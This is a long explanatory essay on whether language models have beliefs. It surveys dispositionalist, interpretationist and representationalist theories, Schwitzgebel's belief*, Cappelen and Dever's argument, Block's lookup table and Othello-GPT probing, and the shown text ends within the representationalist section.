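# Belief and faith in artificial intelligence, and whether belief makes people happy

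## What a belief is and how a language model works

A belief, as philosophers and psychologists use the word, is the attitude of taking something to be true. It need not be solemn, religious or the result of long thought. Most beliefs are mundane, such as the belief that one has a head or that the mug is on the desk. People explain each other's behaviour by ascribing beliefs, and they do the same with dogs and cats. They have begun to talk this way about software too since language models, the programs that produce text in reply to text in assistants such as ChatGPT, came into wide use. Someone might say, for example, "the AI thinks the meeting is on Tuesday". This raises two questions: whether such a remark is literally true, and whether a machine's belief could be reasonable or only blind faith. Whether believing things makes human beings happy is a separate question.

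### Belief and its neighbours

Sydney walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one in it. In this example, from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, what Sydney thinks (that there is beer in the fridge) is a proposition, which is whatever a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. Believing is a stance a person takes towards a proposition, and philosophers call any mental state directed at a proposition a propositional attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, gives the general form as "S A that P", where S is the subject, A the attitude and P the proposition. A person can have different attitudes to the same proposition. Sydney might hope or doubt that there is beer in the fridge, or fear it if she is trying to give up drinking.

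She still has the belief while she is watching television and not thinking about the fridge. It is then a standing belief, stored and ready for use, and it becomes an occurrent belief when it comes to mind.

Sydney's desire for a beer is a state that disposes her to bring something about. Desires, like beliefs, are propositional attitudes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* divides these attitudes into two groups, with suspecting and expecting alongside belief, and wishing and hoping alongside desire. The groups differ in their direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world, so if Sydney believes there is a beer in the fridge and the fridge is empty, she has made a mistake. If she wants a beer and there is none, she hasn't made a mistake, and the world would have to change to satisfy her desire.

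Knowledge requires more than belief. Sydney can believe there is beer in the fridge even if her flatmate drank the last bottle yesterday, but she cannot know it. On the traditional analysis, knowledge is true and justified belief, where justification is what makes a belief reasonable to hold. Edmund Gettier challenged that analysis in 1963. Most philosophers have since revised it but still count knowledge as a kind of belief.

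Supposing something involves less commitment than believing it. When planning a party, Sydney may suppose that the fridge is full and work out how many guests that would serve, but she won't get up for a drink just because she has supposed it. Acceptance is closely related to supposition. It is the decision to treat a matter as settled for some purpose. A person can accept something without believing it, or believe it without accepting it. In an example of Michael Bratman's, someone about to climb a ladder may believe that it is stable but not accept that it is until she has checked, because so much depends on it.

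Assertion is something a speaker does, and it needs to be distinguished from belief because text is nearly all that most people see of a language model. A liar asserts what she does not believe. Still, the two are closely linked, as the philosopher G. E. Moore showed in 1942 with sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Both halves can be true, since it can rain without the speaker knowing, yet nobody can sensibly say the sentence. The usual explanation is that speakers present themselves as believing what they assert, and the second half takes this back. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the oddness disappears. A teacher asks Robin to read out the line on her worksheet and add a comment, and she says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." This makes sense because reading a sentence aloud does not commit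 the reader to what it says.

Belief also comes in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). If someone thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed, her credence that it is open is 3/(3+1), or 0.75. On the standard account, she should pay at most $0.75 for a bet that returns $1 if it is open and nothing otherwise. How credence relates to plain belief is less clear. Someone with a ticket in a fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that she will lose and still regard the matter as open. Yet she may simply believe that her son is at school, even though her credence in that is lower.

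Everything so far concerns believing *that* something is so. Believing *in* someone can be different, as H. H. Price argued in his Gifford lecture *Belief 'In' and Belief 'That'*. Sometimes the difference is only in the wording, since to believe in fairies is to believe that fairies exist. But a blind man who believes in his guide-dog trusts the dog, as well as thinking that it exists. Price's best example is Columbus, who staked his life on a westerly sea route to the Indies. In 1492 some geographers may well have believed in the route too, but only in the sense that they thought there was one. Price also remarked that many people "believe almost to excess in computers", but their trust doesn't show whether computers believe anything.

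### How developers make and run a language model

A language model is an artificial neural network, which is to say a very large calculation arranged in layers. Its result depends on the input and on a great many adjustable numbers, the weights. Developers do not set the weights by hand. They collect an enormous quantity of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a stretch of this text and computes a probability for every token that could come next:

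P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of the input "To be or not to", for which the model might assign the highest probability to "be". An algorithm then compares the prediction with the token that actually followed and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Over a corpus that often runs to trillions of words, these small adjustments produce a network that continues text very well. No programmer enters the sentence "Trenton is the capital of New Jersey", and whatever the model retains of that fact is spread across the weights.

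When the finished model runs, software turns each token of the input into a list of numbers, and each layer in turn transforms these lists. The intermediate numbers are called activations. At each layer, an operation called attention blends information from other tokens into each token's list, in proportion to its relevance. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", for example, attention can link "it" with "class". The last layer produces a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation.

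The context is all the text that goes into the calculation: the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the model's own output so far. In ordinary use, the weights stay fixed during a conversation while the activations change with every new token. If a user writes that the beer is gone, the remark affects the activations for as long as it stays in the context, but it normally doesn't change the weights. The weights loosely resemble a person's standing beliefs, which are stored, and the activations loosely resemble occurrent beliefs, which are currently in mind. This resemblance alone doesn't establish whether either should be called a belief.

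This first stage produces a base model, which completes text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further, first on sample conversations and then on people's rankings of its responses, so that it favours helpful, honest and harmless ones. Many recent models are also trained to write out a chain of thought, or step-by-step working, before the answer. This further training can also shape how an assistant describes itself, so the sentence "As an AI, I have no beliefs" may be better evidence of what its developers rewarded than of whether it has beliefs.

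An agent is a language model inside software that acts on the model's output, for example by searching the web, running a program or placing an order. The software adds the results to the model's context and may keep notes in a file or database after the conversation ends. "The AI" can therefore mean the model alone or the model together with the software and its stored notes.

Millière and Buckner think that how a model learns does not settle what it can do. They use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model cannot reason because developers trained it to predict tokens and it therefore does nothing else. Anyone who reasons this way overlooks the model's later training and mistakes the task that shaped the system for a full description of it. Pointing out the fallacy shows that a short account of a model's training cannot rule out beliefs, but it does not show that the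 model has them.

### What "the AI believes that P" can mean

Suppose a household's grocery-ordering agent, when asked, says there is beer in the fridge, although the delivery records in its context indicate that the fridge is empty. A researcher finds that the agent's activations carry this information, and a minute later the agent orders more beer because the stock has run out. Its answer suggests that it believes there is beer in the fridge, but the information it stores and the information that guides its actions suggest otherwise. People can also say something that doesn't match what they know or how they act, as when someone lies to keep the last bottle, but there is no settled convention for which kind of evidence should count most when deciding what a machine believes.

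Researchers have found such gaps in real models, though the evidence on whether models act on what they say is mixed. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that beliefs recovered from models' internal states can be substantially more accurate than the beliefs the models state. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) reports systematic inconsistencies between the beliefs that role-playing models stated and their simulated behaviour in the Trust Game, where one player decides how much money to hand to another in the hope of a return. But *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) traces much of another apparent gap, between agents' announced decisions and their actions, to the measuring tool. A program that searched free text for the agent's decision often picked up an option that the agent had mentioned only in passing, as in "I could call here,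 but raising is stronger". Once the researchers had two of the models mark their decisions with an explicit tag, the mismatch with the action fell to 0.7% and 1.8%. The two results are compatible, because carrying out a decision just announced is much easier than acting throughout a game on a general opinion about whom to trust.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested the link between words and choices more broadly. They took 500 cases in each of three fields (screening patients for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments) and gave each model 16 different requests about each case. Some requests asked for a probability, others for a decision or a response to a bet. They then tested whether some of a model's answers could be predicted from the rest by assuming that all of them depended on one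 hidden number between 0 and 1, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief. For the most capable models, this method ranked outcomes correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time; for weaker models it did much worse. Outright contradictions, such as giving an event a 60% chance and then refusing a bet on it at 2:1, were also much rarer among the strongest models. So in decisions that depend on a single yes-or-no unknown, a strong model's choices are mostly consistent with the probabilities it gives. The test uses only outputs, so it doesn't show what the model stores.

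"The AI" that believes something might also be the base model, one running conversation, or a character that the model is playing. Smolin and Wilder found that the inferred degree of belief shifts meaningfully as a model works through its chain of thought, which is a reason to ascribe some beliefs to the single conversation and not to the underlying model. A model told to play a flat-earther will write "The Earth is flat", but as with Robin's worksheet, it is far from obvious that anything has asserted it.

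Models can tell reading a sentence aloud from asserting it when the question is about someone else. Zheng and colleagues asked 12 models whether Moore's odd sentences made sense. When a character named Robin was reading the first half aloud, acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points among models that reasoned before answering, compared with 6 points for an ordinary sentence in the same setting. The researchers doubt that the models did this by working out what Robin believes. Some model families named Moore in more than 89% of their reasoning traces, which suggests that they were applying a textbook rule. Even if the models had worked out Robin's beliefs, that would show skill with the concept of belief, which is different from having beliefs.

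Which of these things counts as believing depends on what belief is, and theories disagree about that. Dispositionalists hold that to believe P is to be disposed to act and react as though P were true. Interpretationists hold that a system believes P if ascribing that belief is a good way for an observer to make sense of its behaviour. Representationalists require an internal state that stands for P and functions as a belief. Functionalists count any state that has the right typical causes and effects, whatever it consists of. Normativists add that a belief is by its nature defective if it is false or unreasonable. Eliminativists deny that anyone or anything has beliefs. In *AI and Mental States*, Vogt (2025) shows students how the choice of theory affects whether AI systems count as having beliefs. Someone who thinks a system has beliefs if they best explain its behaviour will say that AI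 systems have them, while someone who takes belief to be distinctively human will say that they do not.

### Three questions

Whether an AI system can believe anything depends on what kind of state it can be in. Whether its beliefs could be well-founded or rest on blind faith depends on how such a state arises and whether evidence would change it. The last question, whether belief and faith make people happy, calls for surveys and experiments on people.

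Answering the first question does not settle the second, since believers hold many beliefs for poor reasons or none. Sydney's belief about the fridge would still be a belief if it came from a lucky guess. The second question does depend partly on the first, because if no AI system believes anything, then strictly none of them has a justified belief or a blind one. One could still ask whether the states of a model that function in some ways like beliefs respond to evidence. That might be the more pressing question for anybody deciding whether to rely on the model's answers.

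Whether a belief makes someone happy is separate from whether it is true or well supported. A false belief can comfort people, and a true, well-supported one, such as a belief about a diagnosis, can make them miserable. If faith made people happier, that would not be evidence that what they have faith in is true. Discoveries about the inside of a language model also could not show whether churchgoers are more content than their neighbours.

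## Belief as a pattern in what a system says and does

Some philosophers think that what a system believes depends on what it does and would do, not on the machinery behind its behavior. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, calls such views superficialist. He uses "superficial" for facts that people can readily observe, such as how someone answers a question, and "deep" for facts about neurons or network weights. If superficialism is right, people could find out whether a language model believes anything by watching its behavior closely enough, without examining its internal workings.

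### Belief as a set of dispositions

A disposition is a tendency to do something when the conditions are right. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. On Schwitzgebel's version of dispositionalism, Sydney's belief that there is beer in the fridge consists entirely of a large cluster of such tendencies. Her behavioural dispositions concern what she would outwardly do, such as saying yes when a guest asks for a beer. Her cognitive dispositions concern the mental states she would enter, such as concluding that she needn't go to the shop. Her phenomenal dispositions concern what she would experience, such as surprise at finding the fridge empty. Sydney's brain produces these dispositions, but on this view she would have the same belief if some other machinery produced them.

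The dispositions hold only when other things are equal. Sydney might tell a guest that the beer has run out because she is saving the last bottle, and that lie is consistent with her believing there is beer left. Schwitzgebel compares beliefs with personality traits. Being an extravert means acting, thinking and feeling as extraverts do, and anyone who did so would be an extravert however their brain worked.

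Schwitzgebel's main practical argument starts from why people care what others believe. Someone choosing a birthday present wants to know whether her friend thinks plaid dungarees are hideous, because she wants to know whether the friend would be pleased to get a pair. She cares about the friend's neural wiring only insofar as it supports those reactions. Suppose philosophers reserved the word "belief" for creatures with the usual human wiring, and coined "schmelief" for the same dispositions on different wiring. Trina, who has the usual wiring, believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, and Jordan, who is wired differently, schmelieves it. Anyone buying presents for both would want a word for what they have in common, and would use it for new acquaintances too, since she wouldn't know how they were wired. People would use this third word the way they now use "belief". He concludes that it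 captures what people meant by "belief" all along, or should have meant.

I think this is a good argument about what belief is, but looking inside a system can still be useful. People can infer thousands of a friend's dispositions from a few remarks because they know other people work much as they do. A language model might answer a hundred questions as a believer would and then answer the next one quite differently, and the best warning of this might come from its internals. So someone could accept that belief consists of dispositions and still want to examine a model's internals to find out what its dispositions are.

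The philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum object that a scientific account of belief should describe the underlying architecture. Schwitzgebel replies that this would produce a science of human or mammalian belief, and that different architecture alone is a poor reason to deny that an alien or a machine has beliefs. The architectural approach also faces a practical difficulty. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that current methods for finding beliefs inside language models are too fragile to give researchers the results they need, and that such work needs grounding in behaviour.

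### Belief* in a chatbot and a robot

Phenomenal dispositions are a problem for anyone who wants to apply this account to AI, because nobody has an agreed test for whether an AI system experiences anything. Schwitzgebel himself thinks that a system with no experiences could at best be an in-between case of a believer. So that people can talk about AI systems in the meantime, he defines belief* (pronounced, if one remembers, "belief-star"), which requires only behavioural dispositions and those cognitive dispositions that can be spelled out in terms of behaviour. A language model believes* that P if it meets five conditions, roughly as follows:

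1. It consistently answers that P when someone asks it directly.
2. It often brings in P when P is relevant to something else it is writing.
3. It rarely denies P, claims not to know whether P, or denies something that plainly follows from P and its other beliefs*.
4. When P and its other beliefs* plainly imply some further claim Q, and Q matters for what comes next, it commonly writes Q or enters a state that makes Q easier to produce later.
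5. All of this stays fairly stable unless the model meets new evidence against P.

To meet the first condition for the claim that Paris is the capital of France, a chatbot has to name Paris whether the user asks in English or German, politely or rudely. The second requires it to use the fact unprompted, for instance by leaving Paris out of an itinerary for a tourist who wants to avoid the French capital. It would fail the third if it often wrote that the capital was Lyon, or that it wasn't sure. To meet the fourth, a chatbot that also believes* that the Louvre is in Paris should say yes when asked whether the Louvre is in a capital city, with or without writing out the intermediate step. To meet the fifth, it should change its answer if given a credible report that the French government had moved to Lyon, but not because a user types "Are you sure?"

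Schwitzgebel's second case is a robot that assists a nurse. One day it leaves a client's pills in a drawer, and while it is away someone secretly moves them. At pill time the next day, the robot rolls to the drawer. This makes sense if the robot believes* that the pills are still there, but is hard to explain by their actual location. Psychologists use the same kind of set-up to test whether young children understand that other people can have false beliefs.

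Schwitzgebel wrote the five conditions for text, but they carry over to the robot with small changes. If a nurse asks before the robot reaches the drawer, it says the pills are there. When the pills are needed, it goes straight to the drawer. If another client needs the same medicine, it plans to go to the same place. Finding the drawer empty gives it new evidence, so it should stop acting as though the pills were there. Schwitzgebel imagines it asking whether somebody has moved them, then searching or calling for help. It would at least not hold out an empty hand to the client. A robot that kept returning to the empty drawer would have a habit of going there, but that would hardly count as a belief about pills.

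In March 2025, Schwitzgebel judged that language models generally failed his conditions. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs, sometimes preferred eggs, and sometimes declined to choose. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element was two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it began with iron, gave iron the wrong atomic number, and ended with cobalt, the correct answer. Even then, he thought models did much better on common knowledge, such as the capital of France, though he pointed to Ganapini, Sokol and Chawla's *Do LLMs Have Beliefs?* (2026) as a qualification.

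Developers have since replaced both models, so his verdict is now mostly of historical interest. Smolin and Wilder (2026) found that the strongest models' probabilities and choices were mostly consistent with each other, which is evidence against assuming that models still contradict themselves constantly. But a model could give consistent answers about one patient's risk of kidney disease and still abandon a fact about chemistry under pressure from a user. To test the fifth condition, researchers would have to ask about the same fact in many separate conversations, giving the model good evidence against it in some and merely insisting that it is false in others.

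The waffle example also seems weaker to me than the manganese one. Plenty of people have no settled view on whether waffles are better than eggs, and they too might answer differently on different mornings. That shows only that they have no belief on that question. Schwitzgebel doesn't expect a sharp line between a model's beliefs* and its less stable responses. He recommends ascribing a belief* when doing so is good enough for the purpose at hand, so a model's responses about a fact might be consistent enough to count as a belief* for a pub quiz but not for writing a prescription.

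### Interpreting a system as a believer

Interpretationists explain belief in terms of how an observer makes sense of a system. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what something will do. Applied to the nursing robot, the physical stance would mean tracking every voltage in its circuits, which is infeasible. The design stance would mean reading the manual and assuming that the robot works as its engineers intended. The intentional stance would mean treating the robot as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe given what it has been exposed to, and what it ought to want given its purpose, then predicts that it will do whatever would get it what it wants if those beliefs were true. For Dennett, to be a believer is to be a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in great variety.

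The condition about prediction keeps the theory from being trivial. Someone could say that a lectern believes it is in the best possible spot and wants to stay there, but this only predicts that the lectern won't move, which everybody already knew. Attributing a belief to the robot lets a person who has no idea how it works predict that it will go to the wrong drawer.

Donald Davidson, another interpretationist, set a much higher bar for having beliefs. In his example, a dog chases a cat and barks up an oak, although the cat has gone up a different tree. We would naturally say that the dog thinks the cat is in the oak. Davidson asked whether the dog also thinks that the oak is a tree, that trees grow, that they need water or that they burn. Without many such beliefs, he argued, there is no reason to say that the dog has a belief about an oak. In his view, any belief depends on a web of related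 beliefs, most of which must be true, because someone who was wrong about everything to do with oaks wouldn't be thinking about oaks.

Davidson also argued that a believer must grasp that beliefs can be mistaken. Suppose a man believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds nothing. To be surprised, in Davidson's sense, he must notice that what he believed differs from what he now sees, which requires the concept of a belief. Davidson concluded that creatures without language have no beliefs. Many people find this a good reason to reject his theory, since it implies that babies and dogs have no beliefs.

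A language model that writes about an oak can also write that oaks grow from acorns, need water and burn, so in words at least it has far more of the web than any dog. It is less clear whether it grasps error. If a user points out that Gareth Evans, not John McDowell, wrote *The Varieties of Reference*, ChatGPT will admit the mistake and correct itself. But the models that Schwitzgebel tried in 2025 were also easy to talk into a claim and then out of it again. An apology is weak evidence that a model grasps error if it also apologises for correct answers. Accepting good corrections and resisting bad ones would be stronger evidence. Davidson also doubted that typed conversation alone could reveal what a machine's words were about, because the person typing cannot see how the machine uses them in dealing with the world.

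In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers proposes a way to use interpretationism without accepting it. He defines a system as having a quasi-belief that P if its behaviour can be interpreted, on an appropriate scheme, as that of something that believes P. Interpretationists would say that this is simply belief, but Chalmers leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. A programmer can then ask whether a model quasi-believes that it is writing code for Linux or for Windows, which affects the commands it will use, without first settling whether the model has beliefs. Chalmers thinks a core of consistent behaviour is enough for many quasi-beliefs, even if the model is too erratic to have them on some subjects. He ascribes them to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, not to the model as a whole.

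Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, worries that the standard for quasi-states is too easy to meet. ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot, mostly turned its users' remarks into questions, so by this standard one might say it quasi-desired to know more about them. To Congdon, the difference between ELIZA and a modern language model feels like one of kind, not degree.

The worry about ELIZA has a fairly good answer. Treating ELIZA as curious stops working after a few lines, because the program only rephrases what it is told. In one published exchange, a company vice-president who didn't realise he was typing to ELIZA complained after only four replies that the conversation was ridiculous. Congdon's other point is harder to answer. He thinks philosophers will eventually have to say whether a quasi-belief is an actual belief, and Chalmers's term only postpones this. The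 term is also easy to misread as "not really a belief", which is a substantial claim that Chalmers's definition does not make.

### From answering questions to believing

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever don't want to postpone the question. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires, plans and knowledge. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a critical study of arguments against mentality in language models, treats them as an exception in defending so much at once, since most commentators concentrate on some particular mental capacity. Cappelen and Dever think that the capacities support each other. Beliefs guide actions, for example, so evidence that a system acts is also evidence that it believes. The part of their argument that concerns belief needs only three premises:

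1. Language models such as ChatGPT understand questions and answer them.
2. Whatever gives reliably correct answers to varied questions on a topic has some knowledge of that topic.
3. Whatever knows something also believes it.

It follows that ChatGPT believes things.

Cappelen and Dever treat answering questions as evidence of belief, not as what belief consists in. If someone finds Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, it is reasonable to conclude that Jones is the murderer, even though an innocent man could be found in the same position. Likewise, they say, imagining a machine that talks without having a mind shows only that talk can mislead, which everyone already knew. Schwitzgebel and Dennett, by contrast, think that the right pattern of dispositions or behaviour is what makes something a believer.

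Cappelen and Dever also reject the usual order of inquiry, in which a philosopher first works out a theory of belief and then checks whether ChatGPT fits it. Biologists found and studied frogs long before anyone could say what makes something a frog. To learn whether Nora speaks Mandarin, people have a Mandarin speaker talk to her, without waiting for linguists to agree on the grammar. Cappelen and Dever think people can likewise just see that ChatGPT answers questions.

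One objection to the first premise is that people who say such things don't mean them literally. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, explains conversation with chatbots as a kind of make-believe. Cappelen and Dever test the suggestion that such talk is merely loose by looking at what people take back when challenged. Someone who says that her fridge is angry with her will drop the claim if a friend asks whether fridges can be angry, but someone who says that ChatGPT told her how to get from Heathrow to central London will insist that it did and describe the route. This convinces me that people mean such claims literally, but it doesn't show that the claims are true.

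To close that gap, Cappelen and Dever claim that people are superb detectors of minds, with a reliability they would put well above 99%. People hardly ever attribute thought to a tree or fail to recognise it in a neighbour. But they built up this record in a world where only human beings could hold a long conversation. A detector that responded only to fluent conversation would have done very well in that world, and it would go wrong as soon as something talked fluently without a mind. Cappelen and Dever raise this possibility in a footnote and reply that readers ascribe minds to fictional creatures with very strange bodies. But those creatures talk and act like people, and their authors have usually made it plain that the creatures think. The reply shows that people don't rely on a human body, but it leaves open whether they rely on human-sounding talk. Developers train language models on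 enormous amounts of human writing, so we would expect the models to sound human whether or not they have minds.

There is also less agreement to explain than Cappelen and Dever suggest. They say users overwhelmingly converge on treating language models as agents with real cognitive capacities, and cite a study of over 600,000 research papers in which anthropomorphic language had become more common. Wilder, in *do llms have beliefs*, finds opinion much more divided, with some people taking it as almost obvious that models have beliefs and others seeing a category error. The research papers are also poor evidence of agreement, since a scientist may write "the model knows" to save space. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, had already warned that words such as "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see these systems as more human-like than they are, and urged researchers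 to keep reminding themselves how the systems work.

The second premise is stronger. Cappelen and Dever imagine Adam, who grants that the assistant Claude correctly named the capital of Spain but denies that it knows the capital. They point out that teachers set exams because correct answers are a sign of knowledge, and that if Claude knows nothing, its long run of correct answers looks like a fluke. The best objection is that a student who has seen an exam in advance may get full marks and know very little. Millière and Buckner point out that language models can also score well without knowing the subject, because their training data contained the test questions or because they exploit a superficial pattern that happens to go with the right answers. Small changes to the questions then lower the score. Cappelen and Dever accept that the link between correct answers and knowledge can fail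 in particular cases. It is strongest where people have asked many questions on a topic and some of them were new. Naming the capital of France is therefore weak evidence by itself, since the answer appears so often in the training data, and a run of correct answers to unfamiliar questions about French geography would be much stronger evidence.

They also warn against treating poor performance as proof that there is no mind. Children say bizarre things, make things up and walk off in the middle of a conversation, and nobody concludes that they have no beliefs. That seems right when the question is whether a child has a mind at all, but a teacher who wants to find out whether she knows her seven times table should look at her mistakes.

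Most philosophers accept the third premise, but in 1966 Colin Radford described a possible exception. A man who is sure he never learned any English history takes a quiz and keeps getting dates right, because he once learned them and has forgotten doing so. He thinks he is guessing. Radford held that the man knows the dates, although he doesn't believe his answers. If Radford is right, a system could retain correct information and produce it on request without the commitment that goes with belief. This might describe a model that gives the right date but abandons it as soon as a user doubts it. The description fits less well if the model keeps to the date, uses it in calculations and explains why the user's alternative must be wrong.

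An opponent can also accept all the connections but start from the certainty that ChatGPT has no beliefs, and conclude that it has no knowledge either and so doesn't really answer questions. Cappelen and Dever use the word "humanist" for an opponent who thinks that language models are too unlike people to have such states. Their argument makes it harder to defend the popular compromise that ChatGPT answers questions but believes nothing. Anyone who holds that view has to say which step fails and why, and it is not enough to say that machines are different.

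### Hard cases

A thermostat switches on the heating when a room gets too cold. Someone could say that it believes the room is cold and wants it to be warmer, and Dennett was willing to count this as a very simple case of belief. But he pointed out that engineers could connect the same control to a float in a tank, where it would regulate the water level, so nothing in the device ties its supposed belief to temperature. The thermostat uses the information that the room is cold only to switch on the heating, and doesn't use it to draw any conclusions. On Schwitzgebel's account it has perhaps one of the many dispositions of a believer, and on Davidson's it lacks both a web of related beliefs and an understanding that beliefs can be mistaken. Superficialists can therefore place it at the bottom of a scale of belief.

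These theories differ on whether a chess program can have beliefs. Dennett once heard a programmer complain that a rival's program thought it should get its queen out early. No line of the code contained such a rule. The tendency came from many parts of the program working together, but the remark accurately described how the program played and was useful to anyone playing against it. An interpretationist like Dennett can take the remark literally. On Davidson's view, the program has no beliefs at all, because it has no concept of error and cannot talk. A dispositionalist would probably say that the program has a small part of the profile, since it moves its queen early but has no tendency to defend the policy, recommend it to a beginner or wonder whether it is wise.

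People's beliefs can also be hard to classify. Suppose a father sincerely says that his children's happiness matters more than their grades, then shouts at his daughter over a B. Schwitzgebel would call this an in-between case. The father has some of the dispositions of a person who believes that happiness matters more, but lacks others, and on this view there is no further fact about what he really believes. Even without a yes or no answer, his daughter can predict that he will say over dinner that her happiness matters more and still get angry when her report arrives with a low grade.

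Such cases make it harder to dismiss a language model's beliefs just because the model is inconsistent. Jessica (2026), in *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, recounts a talk on medical decisions by language models in which an audience member objected to the word "beliefs". The speaker replied that it isn't clear what people's beliefs are either, or whether they are consistent. The reply is partly fair, but the father who is inconsistent about grades also has thousands of beliefs that he acts on all day without trouble, such as where his house is and what his children are called. The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence is inconclusive on whether language models have robust dispositions to act of this kind.

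The lookup table, which the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981, is the hardest case for superficialists. In his thought experiment, programmers store every sensible typed conversation that could take place within an hour. Each time the user types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. For that hour it converses as well as a person, although it only searches a list. Block thought that the machine had no more intelligence than a toaster.

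The table would meet all five conditions for belief* about Paris. It names Paris when asked, rejects Lyon, and places the Louvre in a capital city. It even changes its answer when the user presents good evidence, because the programmers have stored conversations that include such evidence. Assuming that the table experiences nothing, Schwitzgebel can say that it is not a full believer, but it does seem to believe*. He anticipates such results, noting that on a purely behavioural version of superficialism even a lump of balsa wood would have beliefs if it always behaved exactly as a believer does.

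One reply is that nobody could build such a table. If each of 100 lines allowed only ten sensible continuations, the programmers would have to store 10¹⁰⁰ conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Language models are far smaller than that, and Millière and Buckner note that they are not literally lookup tables. They memorise some passages word for word, but they can memorise only so much, and they produce text that was not in their training data. So Block's machine is no reason to think that language models in particular have no beliefs. Cappelen and Dever would add that anyone who uses it to argue that ChatGPT has no beliefs must identify what the table lacks and show that ChatGPT lacks it too.

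Superficialists still have to decide whether the table itself has beliefs. Many people who said the machine knew the capital of France would take it back on learning how it worked, even though its dispositions to answer had not changed. A determined superficialist will say they were right the first time. Anyone who agrees with the retraction accepts that how a system produces its answers affects whether it believes them, and must then say what kind of inner process belief requires.

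## Belief as a state inside the system

Block's table could answer any question about Paris, but it has no single record of the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Every stored conversation contains its own line about the capital. If someone changed one of those lines to "Lyon", the table would give the wrong answer in that conversation and the right answer in all the others. By contrast, if Sydney finds out that the fridge is empty, she changes what she tells her guests, what she writes on her shopping list and whether she gets up for a drink. Representationalists attribute all these changes to a single state in her brain.

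Representationalism, which philosophers such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske defended, holds that to believe P is to have an internal state that has the content P and plays the role of a belief. The content is what the state represents, and the role is what causes the state and what effects it has. The belief that there is beer in the fridge and the desire for there to be some have the same content but different roles. Applying this view to a language model means asking whether any of its activations have contents such as "Paris is the capital of France" and, if so, whether those activations play the role of beliefs.

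### When a state represents something

A state carries information about something when it makes that thing more probable. A wet pavement carries information about rain, but nobody would say that the pavement believes it has rained. Fodor therefore also required a representation to affect what the system does. Sydney's state about the beer meets this condition because it helps cause her to go to the fridge.

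In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate both conditions with Othello-GPT, a language model that Li and colleagues trained on Othello. In this game, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. The model received only lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", with no description of the board or the rules, yet it learned to continue the lists with legal moves most of the time. The researchers then trained a probe, a small classifier, to use the model's activations to classify each square as black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time, so the activations carried information about the board.

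This didn't yet show that the model used the information. The activations might have held only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned the rules during its own training and used them to work out the board. To test this, the researchers edited the activations so that the probe decoded a different board. The model's predictions changed too, sometimes to moves that were illegal on the real board. This is good evidence that its predictions depended on an internal board. Millière and Buckner describe a similar test with grammar. When researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's activations, the model got worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

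A representation must also be able to be wrong. Sydney's state still represents that there is beer in the fridge after her flatmate has drunk it. Information in Dretske's strict sense can't be wrong. He held that a state carries the information that P only if P is certain given the state, so no state could carry the information that there is beer in an empty fridge. His solution was that the information a state carries during a learning period fixes its content. If the state later occurs when that content is false, it is a mistake. Fodor appealed to how a concept's triggers depend on each other. A mule with painted stripes can trigger someone's concept of a zebra, but only because real zebras trigger it. The concept is therefore about zebras, and applying it to the mule is an error.

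Other philosophers look at a state's function, meaning what evolution selected it to do. Goldstein and Levinstein think that training can stand in for evolution here, because it favours weights that reduce errors in prediction. But to predict text well, a model also has to predict falsehoods that many people write, such as the claim that human beings use only 10% of their brains. A state that responds to this claim might have the function of tracking what people say, and it would then be working properly when it responded to a popular myth. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that representing the world can be a good way to predict some text, such as a physics textbook. This is a reason to expect some states to track the facts, but researchers would still have to find out which ones do.

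### Representations without settled beliefs

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations. (Whether a system that has only ever received text can represent the world at all is a separate dispute.) They also test models against more demanding theories, including one that requires the relations among a system's states to mirror the relations among the things they represent. When researchers gave GPT-3 examples that paired names for reds with numerical colour values, it could then pair names for blues with the right values. This suggests that its internal states already partly mirrored how red and blue are related.

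Fodor also required representations to interact as thoughts do in ordinary reasoning. Researchers who traced the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku found that it answered some questions by combining facts it stored separately. They also found that the same internal features were active for a concept in English, French and Chinese. So unlike Block's table, this model used the same internal states in many different conversations.

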